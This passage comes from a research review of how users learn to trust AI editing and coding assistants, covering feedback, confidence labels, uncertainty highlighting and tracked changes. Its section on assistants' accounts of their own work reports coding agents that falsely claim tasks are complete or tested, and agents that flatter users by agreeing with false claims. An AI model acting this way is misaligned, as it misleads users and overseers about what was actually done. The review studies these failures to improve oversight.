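People without feedback could tell right answers from wrong ones to some extent, at least on questions where they felt sure of themselves. Over the first four questions of the second experiment, they accepted 83% of the right answers they had initially disagreed with and 53% of the wrong ones. But they trusted the adviser just as much on the fifth question, even after rejecting many false claims. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may have felt sure enough to keep their own answer but not sure enough to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. An editor could likewise undo bad edits one at a time without ever trusting the assistant less.

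Lower trust didn't always mean much lower reliance. In the first experiment, people who received feedback rated the always-wrong adviser 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, yet 61% took its answer to the last question. Some would have switched anyway because they were unsure, and the researchers estimate that chance alone would produce about 40%.

These experiments differ from editing in that the questions had known answers and the adviser was trying to persuade people. An editing assistant usually just returns the edit, so a bare recommendation with no argument may be a closer match. In the third experiment, far fewer people followed a bare recommendation than followed the persuasive advice, but feedback had a similar effect. With feedback, 25% followed a source that had always been right and 6% followed one that had always been wrong, compared with 19% and 16% without feedback.

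People editing a text often know more about it than these participants knew about physics. The tenant knows that the rent depends on the boiler, and would reject the claim that it doesn't. But the assistant dropped the condition without mentioning it, whereas the adviser stated its wrong answers openly, so the tenant's knowledge helps only if they notice the change. The participants also had just five short conversations in one sitting, with no money at stake, so the results can't show what people learn over months of work that matters to them.

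### Trust over the course of an essay

*Authorship Drift* (Park, Arvi and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from the one that built WordEval, tracked trust through a single writing session. The participants were 302 native English speakers who had used a language model in the past month. They had up to 30 minutes to write an argumentative essay of at least 300 words, with GPT-4.1 in a panel beside the text. Before each new request to the model, they rated from 1 to 7 how much they trusted it to support them in the task and how confident they were that they could finish the task alone. The writers of the best tenth of the essays received double pay.

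On average, trust rose by 0.111 points a turn and self-confidence fell by 0.115. Participants made 4.67 requests on average, so each rating moved by about half a point in a typical session. If people rely on AI when they trust it more than themselves, both changes make them more likely to rely on it.

Trust stayed roughly stable for 76.5% of participants, rose by at least two points for 15.6% and fell by that much for 1%. Those whose trust rose had started at 4.00 on average, compared with 5.96 for the stable group. Part of this difference is guaranteed because the scale ends at 7, so nobody who started at 6 or 7 could rise by two points. The rest may reflect sceptics changing their minds.

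Self-confidence fell by at least two points for 27.5% of participants. This group requested direct edits more often than people whose self-confidence was stable, and were more likely to ask for a draft followed by two edits. Their essays contained more of the model's wording, and they felt less like the authors. Another 10.9% lost self-confidence and then recovered it, and they asked for feedback on their writing more often than those whose self-confidence did not recover.

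The study can't show which came first. Watching the model fix a paragraph in seconds may make writers doubt themselves, or writers who are already struggling may hand over more of the work.

The study also does not show that the writers came to trust the model too much, because nobody scored how good its replies were. A rating of 6 out of 7 may have been about right for GPT-4.1 on a short essay. Park and colleagues suggest that, because writing has no single right answer, people count every fluent reply as a success. If so, trust would rise whether or not the replies were good. Researchers could test this by giving some writers a model that drops a condition from every other paragraph and seeing whether their trust rises as fast as other writers' trust.

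Participants whose trust rose had made more requests for information, such as background facts and evidence for an argument. This gives some reason for concern, because a model can describe an invented study as fluently as a real one. But the researchers didn't check the facts the model supplied.

Only 22% of the 1,410 requests were for edits, and a larger share were for drafts, so the results may not apply to someone who wants help with a finished text.

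### Ten days with a coding assistant

Programmers get more chances to discover mistakes because they can run the code. In *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants*, Shah, Porter and colleagues (2025) surveyed 71 computer science students before a lecture on GitHub Copilot, immediately after it, and after a ten-day project. In the lecture, the instructor showed both correct and incorrect output from Copilot, and the students tried a small task. For the project, each student used Copilot to add a feature to IDLE, a beginners' programming tool with about 23,500 lines of code.

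| Students' own account | Trust rose | No change | Trust fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the lecture | 49.3% | 33.8% | 16.9% |
| After the project | 39.4% | 23.9% | 36.6% |

Of the students whose trust in Copilot rose during the lecture, 40% lost some of it during the project. Half of the class had never used Copilot before, so the demonstration may have raised their hopes too high and the project may have corrected them. The students may also have just had good or bad luck with one assignment. Shah and colleagues can't tell which explanation is right because they didn't record how often Copilot was correct for each student.

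The researchers say that trust increased on average, but agreement with "Overall, I trust GitHub Copilot" barely changed. It went from 2.96 out of 5 to 3.08 after the lecture and 3.15 after the project, and neither change was significant. Agreement with "I know what will happen the next time I use GitHub Copilot" rose much more, from 2.59 to 3.58 during the lecture, which lasted about an hour. The researchers didn't ask students to make predictions, so the study doesn't show whether their added certainty was justified.

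Their written comments are better evidence of learning. After the project, 36.6% of the students said Copilot needs a competent programmer to do part of the work. One described asking repeatedly for the right file and finally having to find it by hand. Another said Copilot designed the feature well but couldn't handle unusual cases. These students had learned which jobs to check or do themselves, which is more useful than a general rise or fall in trust.

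### Developers' beliefs about speed

Even experienced users can be badly wrong about what an assistant does for them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), a study from the AI evaluation organisation METR, covers 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features. The 16 developers worked on open-source projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. For each task, the researchers decided at random whether the developer could use AI. Most developers used the code editor Cursor with the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

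Tasks took the developers 19% longer with AI. They had predicted that it would cut their time by 24%, and after the study they thought it had cut it by 20%. Their error therefore fell from 43 percentage points to 39 after they used it.

The developers did get feedback on the code. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and other developers usually reviewed the finished work. But they never saw how long the same task would have taken without AI. Their predictions of how long each task would take were fairly good, with correlations of 0.64 with the actual times when AI was allowed and 0.59 when it wasn't. People can learn to predict task times because they see the actual time whenever they finish a task, but they get no such feedback on how much time AI saved.

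This belief is about speed, not whether the edits were right, so it isn't trust as this reference uses the word. A developer could judge every edit correctly and still underestimate the time spent waiting for bad ones and rejecting them. But the belief affects the same decision as trust does, since someone who thinks the assistant saves a fifth of the time will keep asking it for edits.

The average also covers a lot of variation. METR's uncertainty range for the slowdown was 2% to 39%. A reanalysis, *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, puts the probability of a slowdown at 66% to 79% and finds the data compatible with both large slowdowns and large speed-ups. So some of the developers who believed AI had helped them may have been right.

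METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools. In a February update, METR (2026) estimated that ten developers from the first study now took 18% less time with AI, with a margin of error from 38% less to 9% more. For 47 new developers, the estimate was 4% less, with a margin of error from 15% less to 9% more.

METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks the true speed-up is probably larger. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those who did take part said they held back some tasks for the same reason.

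If the estimate for the returning developers is roughly right, trust can become accurate even if users learn nothing. A returning developer who believed all along that AI saved 20% would have been off by 39 percentage points in the first study and by 2 in the second, because the tools had improved.

Developers' estimates have since grown. In a survey of 349 technical workers from February to April, METR (2026) found that the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times depending on the question's wording. METR expected this difference because people may use AI for extra tasks that are quick but not very important.

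Nobody timed the respondents, so the survey can't show whether their estimates were accurate. METR looked more closely at seven respondents who had reported at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. It could see the public work of two of them and judged that both had exaggerated.

METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of value. METR weakly favours the explanation that they knew about the earlier study and lowered their estimates accordingly. If so, published measurements may give people some of the feedback that they don't get from their own work. But METR acknowledges that its staff may have overcorrected, or may do work that AI helps with less.

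### Which edits reveal their own mistakes?

Jones and colleagues point out that outcome feedback in everyday life is often late, hard to interpret or missing. All three problems occur with feedback on edits.

| Faulty edit | What the user finds out without checking |
|---|---|
| Code that breaks a tested function | A test fails, often within seconds |
| A one-line fix that becomes a 60-line rewrite | The tests pass, and the extra work comes when somebody next changes the code |
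| A passer-by removed from a photograph, with damage to a hand | The user may see it at a glance |
| A typed number where a spreadsheet needs a formula | The sheet looks right until someone changes the figures behind it |
| A changed figure in a report | Nothing, unless a reader knows the correct figure |
| A letter that is now too blunt | The recipient may reply coldly, but could have other reasons |

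Even with code, users get feedback only on what the tests cover. A programmer quickly learns that the assistant broke a date function, but may not learn that it removed a comment explaining why the function exists.

Uneven feedback can distort trust more than a shortage of feedback on everything. Suppose a user counts every edit as a success unless a failure comes to light. If *r* is the assistant's reliability and *q* is the share of failures that the user discovers, trust settles at:

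1 − *q* × (1 − *r*)

In a hypothetical example, an assistant gets 80% of code edits and 70% of report edits right. The user discovers 90% of the failures in code but only 10% of those in reports. If the user counts undiscovered failures as successes, their trust settles at 82% for code and 97% for reports. The user is nearly right about code but trusts the assistant more with reports, where it is less accurate.

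Trust gained on coding tasks can also carry over to other tasks. A programmer who has watched an assistant's code pass hundreds of tests may expect its edits to the user manual to be just as good, although no test covers the manual.

Users can create their own feedback by checking some edits against the original. They need to choose these at random, because checking only suspicious edits misses errors that look correct. If an assistant gets one figure in ten wrong, checking 30 figures at random gives the user about a 96% chance of finding at least one error. Thirty clean checks can't rule out rarer errors, though, and the user would have to repeat the checks for each kind of edit.

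### When the model changes

What users learn about an assistant applies to the version they were using. OpenAI retired GPT-4.5 during Jones and colleagues' project, so they had to use GPT-5 for the last experiment. On the same questions, GPT-4.5 flattered people in 40% of conversations and GPT-5 in 8%. When it had to argue for a wrong answer, GPT-4.5 backed down in 4.6% of conversations, but GPT-5 never did. Someone who had learned to test GPT-4.5 by pushing back would have needed another method for GPT-5. The participants also differed between experiments, so the new model may not explain all of the change.

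Past experience with an assistant can make a user's trust less accurate after a model update, although direct experiments on how trust responds to updates are hard to find. Suppose a user has seen 200 edits, of which 80% were right, and expects the next one to match the overall average. If an update raises the assistant's reliability to 95%, then after 50 more edits the user has seen about 207 good ones out of 250 and expects 83%, which is 12 points too low. A new user who had seen only the latest 50 would expect 95%. If the update had instead lowered reliability from 95% to 80%, the experienced user would expect 92% after 50 edits, which is 12 points too high.

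A user who knows about the update can give the old edits less weight. If the 200 old edits count as only ten, the user expects 92.5% after the improvement and 82.5% after the decline, so trust is off by 2.5 points in both cases. But this works only if the company announces the change and the user finds out how the new edits turned out. If the update changed nothing, a user who discounts the old edits loses useful evidence.

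A model update can make some of a user's past experience more outdated than the rest. Newer models are much better at keeping long documents intact, but they haven't consistently become better at avoiding unnecessary changes when fixing code. After an update, a user might reasonably disregard what they learned about long documents but keep checking code fixes for unnecessary rewrites. A quick trial isn't enough to judge a new model, because two models that score about the same after two edits can score very differently after twenty.

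The developers in METR's second experiment seem to have noticed that their tools had improved. METR attributes their growing reluctance to work without AI mainly to higher expectations of what it could do, although lower pay ($50 an hour instead of $150) may also have contributed. It is not known whether those expectations rose by the right amount.

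## What can the assistant say or show to correct trust?

Users who can't learn an assistant's reliability from experience may be able to learn it from the assistant, which can state its confidence, mark doubtful passages, show what it changed, or ask the user to think before accepting. Several of these remedies have side effects, especially that users who become warier of bad output may also reject more good output. Some of the evidence comes from people editing emails, code and photographs, and the rest from people taking an AI's advice.

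### Stated confidence

With a confidence statement, the user can judge each edit separately instead of relying on the assistant's average accuracy. If the assistant says "I'm 80% sure this table is right", the statement is useful only if about 80% of the tables it describes this way are right.

In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when an AI's stated confidence is wrong. In the first of two experiments, 126 people guessed which of three cities a photograph showed, saw an AI's suggestion with a confidence score, and then gave a final answer. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but its average stated confidence differed between groups.

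| Average stated confidence | How often people adopted the AI's advice | Gain in accuracy from the advice |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 40% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (accurate) | 57% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (too high) | 70% | 7.2 points |

An error of ten points in either direction reduced the benefit by roughly 40% to 45%. Only 29% of the people with the underconfident AI and 26% of those with the overconfident one identified the problem, and most thought the confidence scores were about right.

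In the second experiment, the researchers told another 126 people whether the AI's confidence was too high, too low or accurate, and showed them during practice whether each answer was right. About three-quarters of the people with a miscalibrated AI now recognised the problem. Those with the overconfident AI followed less of its wrong advice than people in the first experiment, but they also rejected more of its right advice, so their results didn't improve significantly. Their trust in its predictions fell from 5.2 to 4.4 on the researchers' scale, although it was right just as often. Because people got both the warning and feedback on each answer, the experiment doesn't isolate the warning's effect.

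The best response to the warning would have been to take about ten points off the AI's scores and otherwise carry on. Developers can make this correction before users see the scores. If edits labelled 80% turn out to be right 70% of the time, developers can change the label to 70%.

Accurate confidence labels can still be useless for deciding which edits to check. Suppose two assistants each edit 100 tables and get 70 right. The first labels every table 70% likely to be right. The second labels 60 tables 90%, of which 54 are right, and 40 tables 40%, of which 16 are right. Both are perfectly calibrated. If a check takes 5 minutes and a missed error wastes 20, the first assistant's user should check everything, which takes 500 minutes. The second assistant's user should check only the 40 doubtful tables, which takes 200 minutes. The six errors in the other 60 tables waste another 120, for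 a total of 320 minutes.

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) describes a study by Kim and colleagues in which "I'm not sure, but..." made people rely less on a model's wrong answers. The impersonal "there is an uncertainty, but..." worked less well. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers and colleagues, 2025) found that longer explanations raised people's confidence in a model's answers even when the answers were no more accurate. An assistant that writes three paragraphs justifying its edit may therefore gain trust that the edit doesn't deserve.

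### Telling users about limits

Some designers tell users about an AI's weaknesses before they use it. In the skin-lesion study by Ventura and colleagues, one group's introduction showed that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the AI's prediction. The other four groups saw examples of confident or unconfident predictions, or no examples. Only the introduction about limits reliably affected calibration, and only for ratings of individual predictions, not for trust in the system as a whole. An effect on calibration can be good or bad, so this finding alone is a weak reason to add such an introduction to an editing assistant.

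General notices that AI can make mistakes are already common, and Villavicencio and colleagues point out that users often accept wrong answers anyway. A more specific notice might work better, such as one that gives the failure rate for tables when the user asks for a table. The developer would have to measure that rate for each kind of edit, and again whenever the model changed.

Developers seem to like the idea of more information. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating and Designing for Trust in AI-powered Code Generation Tools*, showed 12 developers mock-ups with quality marks on each suggestion, statistics on their use of the tool, and ways to tell the tool what they wanted. The developers thought these could help them judge the tool, but the study did not test whether their judgements improved.

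### Marking doubtful passages

Marks in the text can draw a user's attention to the parts of an edit most likely to be wrong. How well this works depends on how the tool chooses what to mark.

Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, gave 30 programmers three pieces of faulty AI-written code to correct, with up to ten minutes for each. One piece had no marks. In another, the tool marked the tokens the model had given a low probability. In the third, it marked the tokens programmers were most likely to change.

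| Marks | Average time | Tests passed | Marked tokens changed | Unmarked tokens changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.3 minutes | 38% | – | 21% |
| Low model probability | 9.6 minutes | 30% | 26% | 19% |
| Likely to need editing | 8.6 minutes | 50% | 65% | 13% |

Marking low-probability tokens didn't help. A variable can have many good names, so a model gives each a low probability even though none is a mistake. Programmers worked faster with marks on the tokens they were likely to edit than with marks on low-probability tokens, but the speed advantage over no marks was only marginally significant. The differences in tests passed could be due to chance.

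The useful marks were also unusually good because they were based on other programmers' corrections to the same code. The tool marked any token that at least four out of six programmers had changed. An assistant working on a new file has no such corrections to use, but its developer could train a model on records of how users corrected similar edits.

Even these marks missed a bug in one exercise, where the only mark was on a stray "0". Deleting the "0" made the code pass every test the programmers had, so they would have had little reason to look further, but the code still failed in one unusual case. *SpanUQ* (2026), which introduces a method for marking uncertain passages, warns that readers may assume someone has checked the unmarked text. The risk is greatest with methods that ask a model the same question several times and mark the parts that vary, because they won't mark a mistake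 the model makes every time.

Villavicencio and colleagues tested three ways of showing an AI's uncertainty with 192 people. Each person answered eight hard medical questions with the help of an AI that got four of them wrong. One group saw no confidence information. The others saw an uncertainty score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or shading on uncertain words.

| What people saw | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when the AI was wrong | Right answers overall |
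|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty information | 83% | 52% | 66% |
| One score | 77% | 55% | 62% |
| A score for each step | 82% | 52% | 65% |
| Shaded words | 89% | 57% | 65% |

Shaded words made people agree with the AI more, by about 6 points whether it was right or wrong. They hardly helped people tell its right answers from its wrong ones. These figures put d-prime, the measure of that ability, at about 0.9 without marks and 1.0 with shaded words. None of the displays significantly changed the number of right answers.

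Showing scores for each reasoning step also led people to check outside sources less. People with these scores opened a source link for 32% of the questions, compared with 56% for people without uncertainty information, and they searched the web less often. The researchers suggest that the scores may have made people feel able to judge the answer without outside help. If something similar happens in editing, users who see a detailed display of doubts could skip comparing the edit with the original and miss an error they would otherwise have found.

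These participants couldn't easily judge the medical facts themselves, so marks may work better on a letter whose contents the user already knows. The uncertainty scores also came from GPT-4o mini, an older model. It is unclear how much text a mark should cover. In *U-Lens* (2026), people who tried to highlight uncertain passages themselves hesitated over how much to include.

### Warnings about new facts

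It may be easier for an assistant to tell whether an edit adds a fact than whether the fact is true. *Beyond the Chat* (Laban, Vig and colleagues, 2023) applies this idea in a text editor called InkSync. When a suggested edit contains information that wasn't in the user's draft, InkSync warns that the information is unverified and offers search queries for checking it. The researchers checked 200 edits by hand and agreed with the model 97.5% of the time about whether an edit added information.

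They then asked 35 people to adapt emails from a fictional travel agency, such as one for a customer going to Madagascar. The researchers had instructed the model to make some errors, and about half of its suggestions contained them. People rejected 23.4% of the wrong edits without warnings and 43.5% with warnings and search queries. This is one of the few measured improvements in how people handle actual edits, though they still accepted more than half of the wrong ones.

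The published comparison doesn't include how many accurate edits people rejected, so they may simply have become more suspicious of edits in general. If they accepted 90% of the accurate edits without warnings and 76% with warnings, their d-prime, a measure of how well they tell good edits from bad, would be the same in both cases. The email without warnings also seems to have come first, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

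A second reader also helped. When the writer had received warnings and another participant reviewed the finished email with the AI's contributions highlighted, the two together rejected or flagged 73% of the wrong edits.

People made an average of 2.1 checks per email at about 44 seconds each, which took about a minute and a half of a five-minute task. They let through about 0.6 fewer errors per email than they would have at the earlier rejection rate. With half of the suggestions wrong, they spent about two and a half minutes checking for each error they avoided. If only one suggestion in 20 were wrong and the checks worked equally well, avoiding each error would take about 25 minutes, which could be worthwhile for a contract but not for a party invitation.

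The warnings also don't cover deletions. InkSync would not have flagged the removal of the boiler condition from the tenant's letter, because the edit added no facts. An editor could use the same approach to flag edits that remove a condition, a number or a name, but the InkSync experiments didn't test this.

### Showing what changed

Tracked changes let the user judge each edit instead of rereading the whole document. Without them, people have to compare the two versions themselves or accept the new one. Laban and colleagues surveyed 64 American office workers, and 17% said they copied a chatbot's revised version in full.

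In an earlier InkSync experiment with 52 people, some received suggestions as changes they could accept or dismiss within the email, and others received them in a separate chat panel. The first group edited faster, but the improvements in their emails were small enough to be due to chance. They also rated the system slightly more reliable, at 4.1 out of 5 compared with 3.7, although both groups used GPT-4. That difference could also be due to chance, but if it is real, a clearer display can make people trust the same model more.

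Tracked changes work best when there are few of them. If the assistant cuts the tenant's letter from 300 words to 150, the tracked changes show at least 150 deleted words, and the user can easily overlook the condition "once the boiler works" among them. Reordering paragraphs makes this worse, because many programs show moved text as a deletion and an insertion.

People who edit images want similar features. *From Semantic Editing Intentions to Persistent Parametric Controls for AI-Assisted Image Editing* (Amin, Dutoit and colleagues, October 2026) reports interviews with eight of them. Some compared pictures before and after an edit, and one described going back to earlier versions and saving intermediate steps when the AI failed.

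The researchers then built Atelier, an editor that turns a request such as "make the leaves pop" into sliders with suggested settings. Twelve people tried it with and without the AI's sliders. Eleven preferred having them, but on average the group felt less in control with them. They made more than twice as many manual adjustments per minute with the AI's help, and accepted an average of 35% of its proposals unchanged. This suggests that they treated the proposals as starting points. However, one participant admitted to getting hooked on the suggestions and thinking less. Some participants didn't understand why the AI had chosen particular settings, even though they could change them.

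Both versions of Atelier had the same basic editing interface, so the experiment didn't test what before-and-after views or undo contribute. Amin and colleagues also didn't measure how often the AI's proposals were good. Their study shows what editors want and how they work, but not whether any of these features makes trust more accurate.

A record of who changed what can help people remember how a picture developed. In *Who Shaped What?* (October 2026), Sahni, Dierk and colleagues asked 20 people to edit a photograph with an AI and mark which parts they and the AI had shaped. The participants then looked at a record of their requests and the AI's suggestions for each part of the image. Six reconsidered something, such as a contribution they had forgotten or where an idea had come from. One had completely forgotten adding something to a car.

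The study measured how people assign credit, but memory also affects trust. A user who forgets asking for a change may blame the assistant for it, and one who remembers the assistant's good idea as their own may give it too little credit. Sahni and colleagues' record could not settle every such question, because it stored what people and the AI did in each region but not which pixels changed. It also left out changes to light and contrast from a final step that blended the edits. If an assistant redrew a hand outside the selected area, a direct comparison of the images before and after the edit would reveal the change, but a record like this would not.

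### The assistant's account of its own work

An assistant could alert the tenant to the error by reporting, "I halved the letter and removed the condition about the boiler." But the report has to be accurate, and recent studies of coding agents show that it may not be.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (November 2026) sorts false claims in agents' reports by type. Of these claims, 235 (69.3%) overstated what the agent had achieved, and 110 of those described unfinished work as complete. One agent passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but had sent its changes to the wrong place, so the person who needed them never got them. The 69.3% is a share of the false claims, so it doesn't show how often agents mislead people.

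*AgentSWE* (2026), a test in which coding agents build other AI agents, suggests that users should believe bad news more readily than good. The researchers compared the agents' final reports with records of their work and found nine false reports, all of which claimed the work was complete. They found no false reports among the 21 that admitted failure or partial completion, though with so few, the true rate of false admissions could still be as high as 13%. In four of the nine false reports, the agent said its code worked or that it had checked it, but it had never run the final version.

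Another test was more reassuring. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) offered 14 combinations of model and software a shortcut that would make the job look finished. In 12 attempts each, most never claimed success after taking the shortcut, and the worst two did so twice. The projects were small and the instructions were one line long, so an agent had less to keep track of than in a long job.

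A tool can also check an agent's report against the record of what it did. The same study compared agents' final messages with the commands they had run, to find cases such as an agent that claimed the tests had passed without running any. An editing assistant could run a check like this before the user sees the message, and could list the changes by comparing the files instead of relying on the model's account. The list would show that a sentence was deleted, but a person or another model would still have to judge whether it mattered.

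Reporting failures honestly can make a product look worse. Suppose an assistant gets 80% of edits right, and users discover only a tenth of its failures and count the rest as successes. Their trust settles at 98%. If the assistant starts reporting every failure, trust falls to 80%, which matches its actual success rate. A company that judges its product by user trust would see an 18-point drop and might conclude that reporting failures was a mistake.

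### Agreement and questions

Flattery makes an assistant's agreement less informative, and if the assistant agrees whether or not the user is right, its agreement is no evidence that the user is right. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* also tested how coding agents respond when a user insists on something that the project's own documentation contradicts. Codex and Gemini 3.5 Flash went along with the false claim without pointing out the contradiction in all six of their replies. Claude Code, Opus 5, Fable 5 and Kimi K3 never did so in six replies each. Six replies are too few to estimate a precise rate, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

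A user might say that a contract ends in June, when it ends in July, and ask the assistant to correct the summary. If the assistant makes the change without comment, the summary will seem to confirm the user's mistake.

Ibrahim and colleagues argue that flattery reinforces what users already believe and discourages them from questioning the output. They add that a confident tone, citations and tidy structure can lead people to mistake polish for reliability. People also tend to rate flattering models as more trustworthy, so removing the flattery may lower an assistant's ratings without making its edits worse. Those ratings don't measure how much more often people accept bad edits from a flattering assistant, which would be more useful to know.

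When a request is unclear, the assistant can ask a question instead of guessing. This would mainly make the edit more reliable, but it would also show the user that the request was ambiguous. In WordInferBench, Opus 4.6's pass rate was 36 points higher when the instruction pointed to an example than when the agent had to infer the formatting. If a question such as "Should this match the other tables?" had the same effect, and a bad edit wasted 20 minutes, asking would save about 7 minutes on average, so it would be worthwhile if the user could answer in less time than that. But if the assistant asked about every small choice, it would waste the time it was supposed to save, and users might stop reading its questions.

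### Making users think first

Designers can also slow users down, for example by asking them to commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Ventura and colleagues cite research in which this reduced over-reliance and could improve results, even when the AI explained its advice. But answering first may not help people tell good advice from bad. In the re-arrest experiment, people who predicted first were slightly worse at choosing when to follow the AI.

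Few people would write their own version of a letter before asking an assistant to shorten it. The assistant could instead ask what must stay the same. A tenant might type "I only pay once the boiler works", which both the tenant and the assistant could then check the new letter against. A study could easily compare this question with an ordinary "Are you sure?" message, which doesn't direct the user to anything specific.

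The time adds up if the prompt appears for every edit. With the invented figures used earlier for spelling and tables, a ten-second prompt on each of 500 spelling fixes would take 83 minutes, while all 25 errors would waste only 25 minutes. On 200 tables, the prompt would take 33 minutes. Each extra table the user checked would save 3 minutes on average, so the prompt would make up for the time it took if it led to about a dozen extra checks. An assistant should therefore keep such prompts for edits that often fail or that do serious harm when they fail.

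### Less trust, or better judgement?

A remedy can change how readily users accept edits in general, or it can help them find the bad ones. The table shows how each kind would affect User A, discussed earlier, who reviewed 80 good edits and 20 bad ones. The first case is a general warning that would make A stricter but no better at spotting errors. In the second, marks or comparisons would raise A's d-prime from 1.1 to about 2. The last column treats accepting a bad edit as ten times as serious as rejecting a good one.

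| | Good edits accepted | Bad edits accepted | Right decisions | Weighted mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User A with no remedy | 76 | 14 | 82 | 144 |
| After a general warning | 70 | 10 | 80 | 110 |
| With better discrimination | 76 | 7 | 89 | 74 |

The general warning makes A wrong slightly more often, but it still helps if bad edits do enough damage. Better discrimination is preferable in every column.

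In the 2024 experiments, the warning about overconfidence, together with its feedback, worked much like the general warning here and made people use less of both wrong and right advice. Shaded words in medical answers led people to accept more of both. The marks for likely edits in code came closest to helping people tell right from wrong, since programmers changed most of what the tool marked and little else, but those marks relied on other people's corrections of the same code. Failure rates for each kind of edit would be more useful than a general warning but less useful than those marks, because they could help a user decide to check tables and skip spelling but wouldn't show which tables are wrong.

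InkSync's warnings could make people more wary of all edits or better at telling bad edits from good ones. Either effect would raise the share of bad edits that people reject, so we could only distinguish them by counting how many good edits people reject.
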